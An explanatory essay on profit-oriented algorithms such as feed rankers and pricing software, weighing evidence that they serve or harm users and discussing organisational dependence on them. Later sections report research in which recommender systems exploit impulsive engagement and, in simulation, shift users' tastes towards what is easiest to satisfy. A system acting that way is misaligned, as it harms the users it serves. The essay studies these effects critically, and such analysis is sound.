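# Profit-oriented algorithms and the risk of depending on them

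## What profit-oriented algorithms are and what they optimise

A profit-oriented algorithm is an automated system that optimises a commercial quantity, such as revenue, margin, clicks or time spent. Most people deal with several every day. They order the posts in a social media feed, pick the next video, and set ride fares and hotel rates. Their builders choose a number they can measure, and the software searches for the posts or prices that increase it.

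A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, while a pricing system sets the price a buyer pays. Both run in a loop, predicting what people will do, acting on the prediction and recording what they did.

### How a feed gets its order

The earliest recommender systems asked people for their opinions. GroupLens, which helped readers sort through the many messages on the discussion network Usenet in the mid-1990s, collected single-keystroke ratings, and Netflix began with stars. Few users would rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to signals that required no extra effort from users, according to a Partnership on AI text that Preamble republished. These signals were initially clicks on headlines and product purchases, and later included comments and watch time. Such measured activity is usually called engagement.

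In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) used company posts, engineers' papers, press investigations and leaks to piece together how modern platforms select what to show. A platform starts with everything it could show, and automated filters remove what its rules forbid. A fast, rough model then cuts the pool to around 500 candidates. Instagram's Explore page narrows the pool further. It draws on billions of items (Meta, 2023), but only 100 reach the final stage, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*.

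Next, a larger model estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions on each candidate. The documentation that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed (X was formerly Twitter) lists fifteen. They include liking, replying, reposting and lingering on a post, but also muting its author or reporting it. Engineers train such models on past behaviour and aim only for accuracy. A forecast that someone will reply leaves open whether a reply is worth having. The weights settle that:

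score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … + w(report) × P(report)

The platform sorts the candidates by score, then adjusts the order so that one story or author does not fill the top of the feed. Real formulas also penalise spam and low-quality sources, but Thorburn and colleagues found this basic structure at every major news and social platform that had disclosed enough to tell. Some platforms use a neural network to produce the final score instead. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that these platforms still assign a value to each kind of behaviour and train the network on those values, so the weights are in the training data instead of the formula.

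The table scores three posts using invented weights of 1 for a like, 1 for a reply and −20 for a report. In the last column, the reply weight is 5 and the other weights are unchanged.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Local news article | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
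| Political taunt | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

With the original reply weight, the user sees the photo first, then the article, then the taunt. With the higher weight, the taunt moves to first place, although the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The taunt passes the article once the reply weight exceeds about 1.7, and the photo once the weight exceeds 4.

X published its real weights in August 2026. According to a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, relayed by Social Media Today, a like is worth 0.5, a reply about 5, a copied link about 20 and a report −234. One expected report therefore cancels about 47 expected replies. With these weights, the taunt in the table drops back to last, because a 0.4% chance of a report subtracts 0.94 points, while its likes and replies add only 0.53. A feed's ranking therefore depends as much on the predicted probabilities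 as on the weights.

### How companies choose the weights

Engineers set the weights mostly by experiment. In an A/B test, they randomly assign users to the old weights or the new ones and compare the two groups on a business metric. If the metric rises by more than chance would explain, they adopt the new weights. *Pantheon* (2025), which describes a ranker for live-streamed video, reports clicking users, watching time and the value of the digital gifts that viewers send. A gain of 0.1% in clicking users counts as significant at that scale, and the new ranker gained between 0.5% and 1.7%. Engineers at Instagram have fitted a statistical model to the results of many such tests to learn how each setting affects the company's main metrics.

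"Platforms maximise engagement" is a loose description, because platforms have objectives at several levels. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguishes four. The ranking formula contains predicted clicks and similar measures. Launch decisions are based on clicks or impressions in a test of one or two weeks. Teams have goals over six to twelve months, which the company measures against a holdout group of users who did not receive the new features. At the highest level, the company tracks daily users and revenue.

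Predicted clicks are thus a proxy several steps removed from profit, and optimising for them can work against the company's own interests. Facebook once removed some quality terms, mainly those against clickbait and ad farms, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, with impressions up by around 0.4%, but after two years they were less active. A two-week test would therefore have misled Facebook about how to keep users active. Cunningham and colleagues add that finding the weights that keep users longest would take many large, long experiments, so platforms try only a small part of the possible settings. Some choices that appear to put profit ahead of users may therefore fail to serve the company's own goals.

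### How a pricing system works

A pricing system starts from demand, the number of people who would buy at each price. Suppose a shop pays $40 for a pair of headphones and estimates from past sales that 200 − 2p people a week will buy at price p. Its expected profit is the margin times the number of buyers:

profit(p) = (p − 40) × (200 − 2p)

The weekly profit is $1,600 at a price of $60, $1,800 at $70 and $1,600 at $80, so the system charges $70. If it were set to maximise revenue instead, it would charge $50, sell 100 pairs and make a profit of only $1,000.

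If 45 people buy that week instead of the predicted 60, the system lowers its estimate of demand (to 185 − 2p, if the slope stays the same) and charges about $66 the following week. But a shop that only ever charges its current best guess learns about demand only near that price, so a careful seller varies prices on purpose, giving up a little profit to learn more.

Plenty of pricing software is simpler than this. Some follows a fixed rule, such as "charge 1% less than the cheapest rival". It estimates nothing, and a manager can read the rule and predict what the software will do. A demand model like the shop's adds an estimate, but the manager can still point to the demand curve to explain why the price is $70. A learning system doesn't need an explicit curve. It tries prices, records the profit from each and shifts towards those that earned more. It may also learn responses to rivals' prices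 that nobody programmed, which is why economists ask whether such systems can keep prices high without any agreement between sellers.

Feeds have moved in the same direction. A chronological feed follows a fixed rule, while the weighted score is a model whose settings people chose. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), a paper on Pinterest, describes software that learns which weights to apply to each request. Many platforms instead apply one set of weights to everybody for long periods. In *AgenticRecTune* (2026), AI agents propose new settings, and A/B tests compare these with the settings already in use.

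Prices can vary in two ways. Dynamic pricing follows supply and demand and gives every buyer the same price at a given moment, as when a hotel raises its rates as its rooms fill. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, sets one buyer's price using data about that buyer, typically to estimate the most they would pay. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement on personalised prices that sellers do not disclose. According to National Law Review, the proposal's examples include a higher milk price for a household whose data indicate children and a higher fare for someone who has no competing ride app installed.

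Pricing based on location can be either dynamic or personalised. Charging more for a longer delivery is dynamic pricing, because distance changes the cost of serving anyone at that address. A retailer that raises its online price because a particular shopper is standing in its car park has personalised the price. The same software may do both, since it can set a price for one person when that person's data is included in its demand estimate.

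### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing that matters. Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary targets in the 1970s, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) gives a model of a feed in which the reasons are easy to see. It writes the predicted behaviour towards item i as a sum:

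y(i) = v(i) + b(i) + ξ(i) + e(i)

Here v is the item's true value to the user, b is the user's bias towards engaging with it whatever its value, ξ is noise from limited data, and e is the effort the item's producer puts into provoking the behaviour. As long as nobody acts on y, it may track v well enough. But sorting by y brings up every item with a large total, including items with a small v whose other terms are large.

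The e term also grows once producers learn what the algorithm rewards. The week after X released its weights, Social Media Today told readers that the best way to maximise reach was to optimise for re-sharing. X had foreseen some of this. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the company withheld the models that predict rule-breaking so that spammers could not use them to evade detection.

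Replies on X illustrate the b term. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that the reply predictor had contributed most to users seeing ragebait, because angry replies, like friendly ones, raised a post's ranking. X responded by multiplying that prediction by 15 when the post came from a friend. In the table above, with the reply weight at 5, that would lift the holiday photo from 0.40 to 1.80, well above the taunt. Bier claimed a very large drop in ragebait, but Engadget's reporter did not see one in their own feed.

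Maximising average engagement can also reduce average utility across users, even where engagement tracks each person's interests. In the model of *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a user picks one of the items on offer or none, and the formulas imply that a user who engages with probability p has an expected utility of −ln(1 − p). For any one user, more engagement therefore always means more utility. But a feed that gives each of two users a 50% chance of engaging has higher average engagement than one that gives the first user an 85% chance and the second 10% (50% against 47.5%), yet lower average utility (0.69 against 1.00). This is because utility rises steeply when an item suits someone very well.

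Proxies are less of a problem in pricing, because the shop wants profit and can measure its profit on a sale almost exactly. But the profit formula, (p − 40) × (200 − 2p), includes no measure of the buyer's gain, not even a rough one.

### What counts as user welfare

Whether users gain depends on whether the standard is reflective judgement, consumer surplus or health. Under reflective judgement, people are better off when they get what they would endorse after thinking it over. Moehring and colleagues use "long-term user value" in this sense, putting people's considered aspirations above their impulses. Consumer surplus is the most a buyer would have paid minus what they did pay. A customer who would have paid up to $95 for the headphones and pays $70 gains $25, and the 60 buyers in the example together gain about $900 a week. Health covers outcomes such as sleep and depression, which can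 worsen even when the person is satisfied with the exchange.

These standards can conflict over a single evening. Someone who watches short videos on a free app until two in the morning may have had entertainment worth paying for, slept badly, and woken up wishing they had stopped at midnight. Researchers judge what such a person wants mainly from what they do (revealed preference) and what they say when asked (stated preference). Engagement ranking relies heavily on revealed preference. Neither is the same as welfare, since people click by reflex and give survey answers that flatter them.

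A commercial target is not harmful in itself. The shop's price of $70 suits the shop and still leaves its buyers $900 better off. A feed with no engagement has no users, and the Partnership on AI text notes that this is true whether advertisements, subscriptions or donations fund the service. Even the BBC, a public broadcaster, uses engagement to guide its recommendations. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) says that ranking by engagement "may or may not" serve value, which is why platforms add other signals. The business model affects the strength of a platform's incentive to increase engagement. Moehring and colleagues point out that on a platform funded by advertising, extra hours of use bring in more advertising revenue and more data for targeting the advertisements.

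### What dependence means

An organisation depends on a system when it can no longer check, overrule or replace it without serious loss. Heavy use alone does not create dependence. For example, a hotel can let software set every rate without depending on it, as long as its manager can spot a wrong rate, change it, and move to another supplier next season without serious loss.

Each of those abilities can weaken separately. Systems get harder to check as they become less legible. According to X's documentation, the company removed every hand-engineered feature from its feed and uses a neural network to determine relevance. This simplifies the engineering but leaves staff fewer readable parts to inspect. A retailer that rents its pricing software may not hold all the data behind a price, but regulators are unlikely to accept "the vendor did it" as a complete defence, according to National Law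 Review.

A person needs both skill and nerve to overrule a system. Deskilling is the loss of that skill because the system now does the work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it, keeps people who still have the skill from using it.

Lock-in prevents replacement by making it too expensive or difficult to switch to another supplier or method. A mild case can arise within one company. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes how Pinterest's engineers hand-tuned weights to maximise engagement, then found that any change to the underlying ranker could make those weights unsuitable, so they could not improve one part without redoing the other. They ended up retraining the two together.

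An organisation can become dependent on an algorithm even when the algorithm optimises for the right thing. A hospital can come to depend on scheduling software that serves its patients well, and realise it only when the software fails or the supplier doubles the fee.

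## The view that serving profit mostly serves users

People who think that profit-oriented algorithms mostly serve users argue mainly that a firm that wants its customers to return has a reason to please them now, whatever metric its software maximises. They assume only that losing customers is expensive, not that firms are benevolent. They also claim that organisations that rely on algorithms usually do so because the algorithms make better decisions than their staff would.

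### Why a firm would want satisfied users

The argument starts from revealed preference. If someone could read a book in the evening but opens a video app instead, the simplest explanation is that they prefer the app, and anyone who thinks otherwise should give them a reason. By the same logic, a person who keeps returning to a shop or a feed is probably getting something worthwhile from it.

The need for repeat business could restrain a firm. Suppose the headphone shop in the previous section could make an extra $10 today by steering a regular customer towards a worse pair, and that the customer is worth $200 in future profit. Steering is profitable only if it raises the chance of losing the customer by less than 5 percentage points, because 5% of $200 is $10.

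For this to work, the customer has to find out that the headphones were worse. If they never do, steering them costs the shop nothing. They also need another shop to go to. And their decision to stay or leave has to reflect their own judgement, because a person who wishes they could stop opening an app, but doesn't, looks just like a satisfied user in the company's data. Finally, repeat business has to be worth a lot to the shop. A shop that sells wedding dresses has few repeat customers to lose, though it may still fear bad reviews.

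Facebook's experiment with its quality terms, described in the previous section, fits the argument fairly well, because the worse feed eventually reduced user activity. But the drop took two years to appear, which is a long time to wait for a warning.

Gardner and Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defend pricing software in *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?* They argue that sellers have always charged too much or too little while searching for the best price, and that software makes the search faster and cheaper. Accurate prices prevent shortages, direct goods to the people who value them most and show firms where to invest. Small firms can rent a pricing tool they could never afford to build, which helps them enter a market and compete. "Value most" here has to mean "will pay most", which depends on a buyer's income as well as on how much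 they want the product.

### What happened when retailers personalised their rankings

A retailer that chooses what each shopper sees first could use that power to push its most profitable products. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly and colleagues (2023) studied whether a large online retailer did this, and how much its customers lost as a result. The retailer had run a large randomised experiment comparing personalised rankings with a bestseller list that was the same for everyone. Shoppers who saw personalised rankings searched more and bought more.

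Buying more doesn't necessarily make shoppers better off, so the researchers estimated a model of how people search. They used it to infer the objective of the retailer's algorithm and to calculate consumer surplus. The algorithm put some weight on profitability, but personalisation still increased consumer surplus substantially. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers may favour customers in this way to retain them and grow over the long term.

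*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that the experiment's gains were not evenly spread. A substantial average gain can leave some shoppers with very little.

Bestseller lists are easy to improve on for people with unusual tastes, and an online experiment in *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) helps to explain why. It tested average ratings, which pool people's opinions much as a bestseller list pools their choices. When participants all ranked the products the same way, the ratings helped them choose better and earn more. When tastes differed, the ratings left average earnings unchanged and shifted money towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favour.

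Wayfair, an American furniture retailer, ran a similar test with 9 million customers for two years from January 2020. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports that customers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought, and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same product category, than customers who saw bestsellers. Returns are better evidence of welfare than clicks, because buyers have seen the product at home by then. Zuber worked for Wayfair, which is a possible conflict of interest, although outsiders could hardly have run the experiment.

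Korganbekova and Zuber also simulated a browser rule that clears a shopper's history after seven days of inactivity. The rankings got worse with less data, and consumer welfare in the model fell from $25 to $18. Shoppers who were sensitive to price and found searching a burden lost the most. Personalisation may therefore matter most to people who are careful with money, contrary to what critics of data collection usually expect.

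Even when both sides gain, the firm may take the larger share. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) reports a field experiment in which recommendations generated a surplus of $56,631, or 3.8% of the retailer's sales. The retailer received two-thirds of this as extra revenue, and customers received the rest through lower prices. This probably overstates the retailer's share, because revenue is counted before costs are subtracted.

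### Ranking for revenue and ranking for the customer

These experiments compare personalised rankings with cruder ones, so they don't show how much better off customers would be if the retailer ranked products purely for their benefit. Greminger (2022) estimated this for hotels in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, using 166,039 searches on the travel site Expedia in 2012 and 2013. Expedia had put the hotels in random order in about 30% of these searches, which made it possible to separate the effect of a hotel's position from that of its quality.

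A higher position added more bookings for cheaper hotels than for expensive ones, and it generally added more for the hotels that people liked most. This brings the goals of earning profit and serving users closer together, because Expedia earns nothing from putting an expensive hotel at the top if nobody books it. If moving a $200 hotel up the list brings one extra booking and moving a $120 hotel up brings two, moving the cheaper hotel brings in more money ($240 against $200).

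Greminger then simulated several rankings and compared each with random order. The ranking designed for consumer welfare was worth $12.20 to each person who booked, and the ranking designed for revenue was worth $9.30. Expedia's ranking at the time was worth only $2.15. On these figures, a better algorithm for maximising revenue would have gained customers $7.15 per booking, more than the further $2.90 they would have gained from changing its goal to their welfare.

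This result depends on the model of how people search. Two earlier studies of the same Expedia data, by Ursu and by Compiani and colleagues, found more conflict between revenue and consumer welfare. Greminger argues that their models underestimate how quickly bookings decline down the list, and shows that his own fits this pattern better. But he leaves out sponsored positions, where a hotel can pay to appear above one that guests would prefer.

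A more serious problem is that hotels can change their prices. *The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) also used Expedia data, and modelled what hotels would charge once the site personalised its rankings. With prices fixed, personalisation increased consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue. But guests who see hotels that suit them are less likely to switch to a cheaper one, so hotels can charge more. After hotels adjusted their prices, consumers were worse off than before personalisation, by 5% of booking revenue. Hotel profits rose by 4.9%, but consumers lost nearly twice as much as the hotels gained.

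Kaye's price rises come from a simulation, so they show only what could happen in such a market. Still, they are a problem for the argument from repeat business. Total booking revenue barely changes in the simulation, so the site could not easily tell from its accounts that customers are worse off. Guests who pay more cannot know that the ranking is the reason. A randomised experiment would also miss the effect if both groups of shoppers saw the same prices, so the gains measured in the retail experiments may leave out some of personalisation's effects on the market.

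### Why relying on a formula can be rational

The case for relying on algorithms is much older than online shopping. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared how well experts and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as who would succeed in training or commit another crime. In nearly every study, the rule did at least as well as the experts.

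Grove, Zald and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. The statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on how the researchers analysed the data, the methods were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. The methods kept their advantage over more experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when they had information from interviews.

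Part of the explanation is consistency. A formula gives the same answer to the same case every time, while a person's answer varies with mood, fatigue and the previous case. Suppose a rule's scores correlate at 0.50 with the outcome, and an expert follows the same rule but adds random variation with half the variance of the scores. The expert's correlation falls to about 0.41 (0.50 divided by the square root of 1.5), even though the expert knows everything in the rule.

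Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. So the evidence supports using the formula by default and overruling it because of a specific fact that it doesn't include. It gives much less support to overruling the formula merely because its answer feels wrong.

People often do the opposite and abandon a good forecasting model after seeing it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to predict business students' performance from their applications, or to rank US states by number of airline passengers. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw the results. Others made their own forecasts, did both or did neither. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts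 or a person's.

Participants who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. This preference reduced accuracy, because the human forecasters in the airline task made nearly twice as much error as the model. The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People who hold the optimistic view think a manager who switches off the pricing software after one absurd price is making the same mistake, and that too little trust in algorithms may harm organisations more than too much.

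These studies measure how accurately a rule predicts a chosen outcome, but they don't show that the outcome was the right one to choose. A hotel that relies on its software because it's accurate may also gradually lose the staff who would notice if it became less accurate.

### What the view implies, and which conditions critics reject

The argument leads to fairly definite expectations on most of the disputed questions.

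| Question | What holders of the view should expect |
|---|---|
| Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they want? | Mostly, over periods of a year or more, because people leave feeds that disappoint them |
| Can a redesign serve users better? | Yes, and companies will adopt redesigns that keep users without a law that requires it |
| Do pricing algorithms weaken competition? | Only where sellers are few and new ones cannot easily enter |
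| Do personalised prices hurt customers? | Some pay more, but others can afford things they would have gone without |
| Can organisations overrule or leave their systems? | Usually, and most of those that stay do so because the system performs well |
| Which safeguards help? | Those that stop people from rejecting good advice, as well as those that catch bad advice |
| Do AI assistants bring the same risks? | They are limited as long as users can compare assistants and switch |

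Gardner and Londoño point to simulations in which pricing algorithms colluded less once new sellers could enter the market. They conclude that governments should remove barriers to entry and enforce existing antitrust law before writing new rules for software. The evidence on personalised prices supports the view less clearly. Dubé and Misra (2017), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, found that more than 60% of one firm's customers would pay less than under a single price, but that total consumer surplus would fall by 23%.

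Critics reject some of the conditions more firmly than others. On self-control, Uğurel and Yabe write that choices can be a poor guide to welfare because people give in to temptation, repeat old habits when better options exist, and settle for something acceptable when they have too much to think about. A system that learns from those choices may reinforce them. On informed choice, critics can point to Kaye's hotel guests, who pay more without knowing why.

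Whether people have real alternatives depends on the service. A Wayfair customer can easily switch to another shop's website, but someone who leaves a social network loses access to what their friends post there. The evidence for the optimistic view comes largely from shopping, where buyers pay, compare prices and can return a bad purchase. Users of a free feed can't get back time they regret spending on it, and the company may have no record of that regret.

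## The view that commercial targets depart from what is good for users

A commercial target can depart from what is good for users in two ways. A company may want satisfied users but measure the wrong thing, for example by recording how long people watch but not whether they regret it. Or it may know what is good for its users but earn more by giving them something else. Better measurements would help with the first problem, but a company with the second could use them to work out how much regret people will put up with before they leave.

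Suppose a video app can give a user one of two sessions. In the first, she watches for 20 minutes and gets something worth 10 to her. In the second, she watches the same 20 minutes and then another 40, each of which lowers that value by 0.2 because she would rather be asleep. The longer session is worth only 2 to her (10 − 8), but it scores higher on any test that counts minutes. A well-meaning company that mistakes minutes watched for enjoyment will choose the longer session, and so will a company that knows the difference but sells advertising by the minute.

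### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, focus on how platforms mismeasure what users want. They compare a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest who ate them was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform aims only to make users happy, so its failures can't be due to greed.

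Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. Items arrive one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- p, or moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- q, or span, is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
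- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.

A session has a wanted part and an overrun. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives the user a net gain of v − W. After that, the reflective self would like to stop, but it gets the chance only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Therefore:

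expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

The two evenings fit these formulas. If each item is a one-minute video, with v = 0.7, W = 0.2 and q = 0.95, the wanted part lasts 20 minutes and is worth 10. When p = 0, the user stops there. When p is about 0.976, she overruns by 40 minutes and her utility falls to 2. When p is about 0.980, she overruns by 50 minutes and her utility falls to 0. If p rises any further, she stops opening the app.

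The setting that maximises engagement therefore produces a 70-minute session that is worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever moreishness is the only thing the platform can change. The platform's data would show viewing time climbing steadily until the user suddenly quit.

### When more engagement helps and when it hurts

Session length and utility can also rise together. This happens if the platform finds better videos, so that v and q rise while p stays at zero. The platform can't tell from session lengths alone whether it has made its videos better or merely harder to stop watching.

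Gripping videos are often enjoyable too. Suppose that v in the example rises with moreishness, from 0.7 at p = 0 towards 0.95 as p approaches 1. Utility is then highest at p = 0.8, where the user watches for 24 minutes and gains 13.2. Engagement is highest at about 95 minutes, where she again gains nothing. Some moreishness benefits her here, so removing all of it would also be a mistake.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content is worse for users than the best content available, it must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. The second case can happen to people with perfect self-control. For example, someone fixing a tap may need to watch a 30-minute series of videos with a net gain of 0.2 a minute, or 6 in total, because the platform didn't show them a 20-minute series with a net gain of 0.5 a minute, or 10 in total.

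Maximising engagement is provably nearly as good as maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. In the example, if p never exceeds 0.1 and every v is within 0.01 of 0.7, a user whose best session lasts 20 minutes loses at most about 0.5 out of 10.

Showing more thumbnails on a screen also makes an impulsive click more likely. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering one, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two thumbnails and 65% with ten. But more thumbnails also give the user's reflective self better options, so the best number depends on the content. A test that counts engagement will usually lead a platform to show more thumbnails than are best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which it leads to fewer.

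A platform can look for moreishness in other data. It can survey people after their sessions and check whether satisfaction falls as very long sessions get longer. It can also watch for sessions getting longer while fewer people open the app, or for many people leaving as soon as they see a reminder to take a break.

This argument assumes, as Kleinberg and colleagues do, that a person's welfare is whatever their reflective self judges it to be. A defender of revealed preference could reply that 40 minutes of viewing is also evidence of what someone wants. That reply is less convincing when the same person has added break reminders to her own feed. Experiments are needed to estimate p on real feeds, and a later section covers them.

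Another assumption is that the reflective self predicts the overrun correctly and stays away if the visit isn't worth it. This favors platforms more than it may appear to, because it means a platform can waste almost all of the benefit but can't leave anyone worse off on average than if the app didn't exist. Someone who underestimates the overrun could lose on every visit and still not quit, so the warning that quitting provides would never come. The model also leaves out habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues say may play a major role in overuse.

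### Rewarding only part of the job

The headphone shop from the first section shows the other kind of divergence, which occurs without any measurement error. When the shop raises its price from $60 to $70, its weekly profit rises by $200 and consumer surplus falls by $700, so it would charge $70 even if it knew both figures exactly.

An app that advertisers pay 5 cents a minute has a similar reason to prefer the 60-minute session, which earns it $3 rather than the $1 it gets from the 20-minute session. Knowing both of the user's selves perfectly would only help the app find the 70-minute limit.

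Economists have studied this problem in ordinary jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, set out to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and staff who would respond strongly to bonuses. They argue that most jobs involve several tasks, some of which are hard to measure, and that a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others.

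Suppose a team at a video company divides ten hours between increasing watch time and checking quality, and the value of its work is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a fixed salary, the team splits its hours evenly, and the work is worth 25. When the company offers a bonus for watch time, the team works twelve hours but spends eleven of them on watch time, so the work is worth only 11. The bonus lowers the value of the work by drawing hours away from quality, even though the company measures watch time without error.

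A company funded by advertising is in the same position as that team. Advertisers pay it for users' attention rather than for benefits to users such as better sleep. The argument works only if holding attention conflicts with what is good for users. If making users' lives better were the best way to hold their attention, paying for attention would reward that too, as people who trust in repeat business expect.

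### Optimising an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when software optimises only some of the things its designer cares about. In their example, a feed's designer values the sum of advertising revenue, interaction quality, content diversity and community well-being. To represent limited attention and screen space, they cap the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The software maximises only the first two, because they are easier to measure.

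The table shows one possible path for a feed that starts with high diversity and well-being. The starting amounts are invented, but the limit and the sum are the same as in the example.

| Revenue and interaction quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score the software maximises | Total value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
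| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the software improves the feed, because revenue and interaction quality are scarce and can be increased without reducing diversity or well-being much. The total value to the designer peaks when all four amounts are equal. After that, the software's score keeps rising while the total falls, eventually below where it started. An early test of such a system could therefore give an accurate and favourable result that does little to predict the eventual outcome.

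Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising any incomplete objective can eventually push the total below any given level. The proof assumes that pushing any attribute far enough makes the outcome either impossible or not worth having, and that at least one neglected attribute can fall very low. In the table, the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero, so the damage is limited to 3.5 points.

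The theorem also concerns software that optimises to the limit. Real platforms may stop well short of it because they try only a small part of the possible settings, as Cunningham and colleagues reported. The loss of users also limits how bad a feed can become.

The remedies in the paper are to hold the neglected attributes constant or to revise the objective regularly. A designer who checked the feed at the second row of the table would see that all four attributes now mattered equally and would stop pushing two of them. Revising the objective works here because the designer wants all four. A company that cares only about revenue has no reason to revise its objective, so the same mathematics can describe either a mistake or a deliberate policy.

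### Gaining by changing what people want

The discussion so far has assumed that users' tastes are fixed. A recommender system that plans ahead can also move people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. More content is available for some tastes than for others, and people with strong or predictable tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated how recommenders can change users' tastes. Their artificial users all start with similar tastes, which drift towards whatever the users expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. One system maximised engagement with the next item only. Another used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, to maximise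 engagement over the whole series of interactions. The second system drove most users towards the same narrow range of tastes, although nobody had programmed it to change them.

Whether this was good for users depends on which of their tastes count. The researchers scored the items users chose by the tastes they had at the time, the tastes they began with, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

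| Tastes used for scoring | Next item only | Long-term engagement | Long-term engagement with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system did 31% better than the short-sighted one by users' current tastes. It did much worse by their original tastes and by the tastes they would have had with a random feed, and worse than showing them items they cared nothing about. The last column shows a system that was also rewarded for items users would have liked under either of those other tastes. It got somewhat less engagement and scored far better on both, though partly because the researchers trained it on those measures.

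Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulating users would benefit the system, and they acknowledge that this may not be true everywhere. The simulation therefore shows that the incentive can exist, but not how strong it is on any real platform. The short-sighted system had no incentive to plan a change in users' tastes, but it still shifted them somewhat in the same direction, so banning long-term planning wouldn't remove the effect.

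A deeper difficulty with the argument is that the users whose tastes changed most are content with what they get, so asking them would not reveal a problem. Anyone who says they are worse off has to give weight to tastes they no longer have or never developed. Watching things can also change people for the better, as when a beginner learns to enjoy opera, and a system that held everyone to their original tastes would prevent that. Carroll and colleagues accept this point and treat a large departure from both of their standards as a reason to investigate.

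### Inferring utility from return visits

If engagement within a session mixes impulse with considered choice, the decision to come back may say more about what users value. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes to infer this from the timing of their visits. The researchers work at Meta, which has an interest in the answer.

In their model, every visit makes further visits more likely for a while. This boost fades quickly after a moreish session and more slowly after a valuable one. With the fading rates they use in most of their tests, 37% of the boost from value remains after one unit of time, compared with less than 2% of the boost from moreishness. The software compares the items that came before quick returns with those that came before later ones to estimate separately how moreish and how valuable each kind of item is to that user, and can then rank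 items by value alone.

In a simulation with artificial data, ranking by estimated value gave users the highest utility possible, while ranking by a mixture of value and moreishness gave little more than half of that when the two conflicted even slightly.

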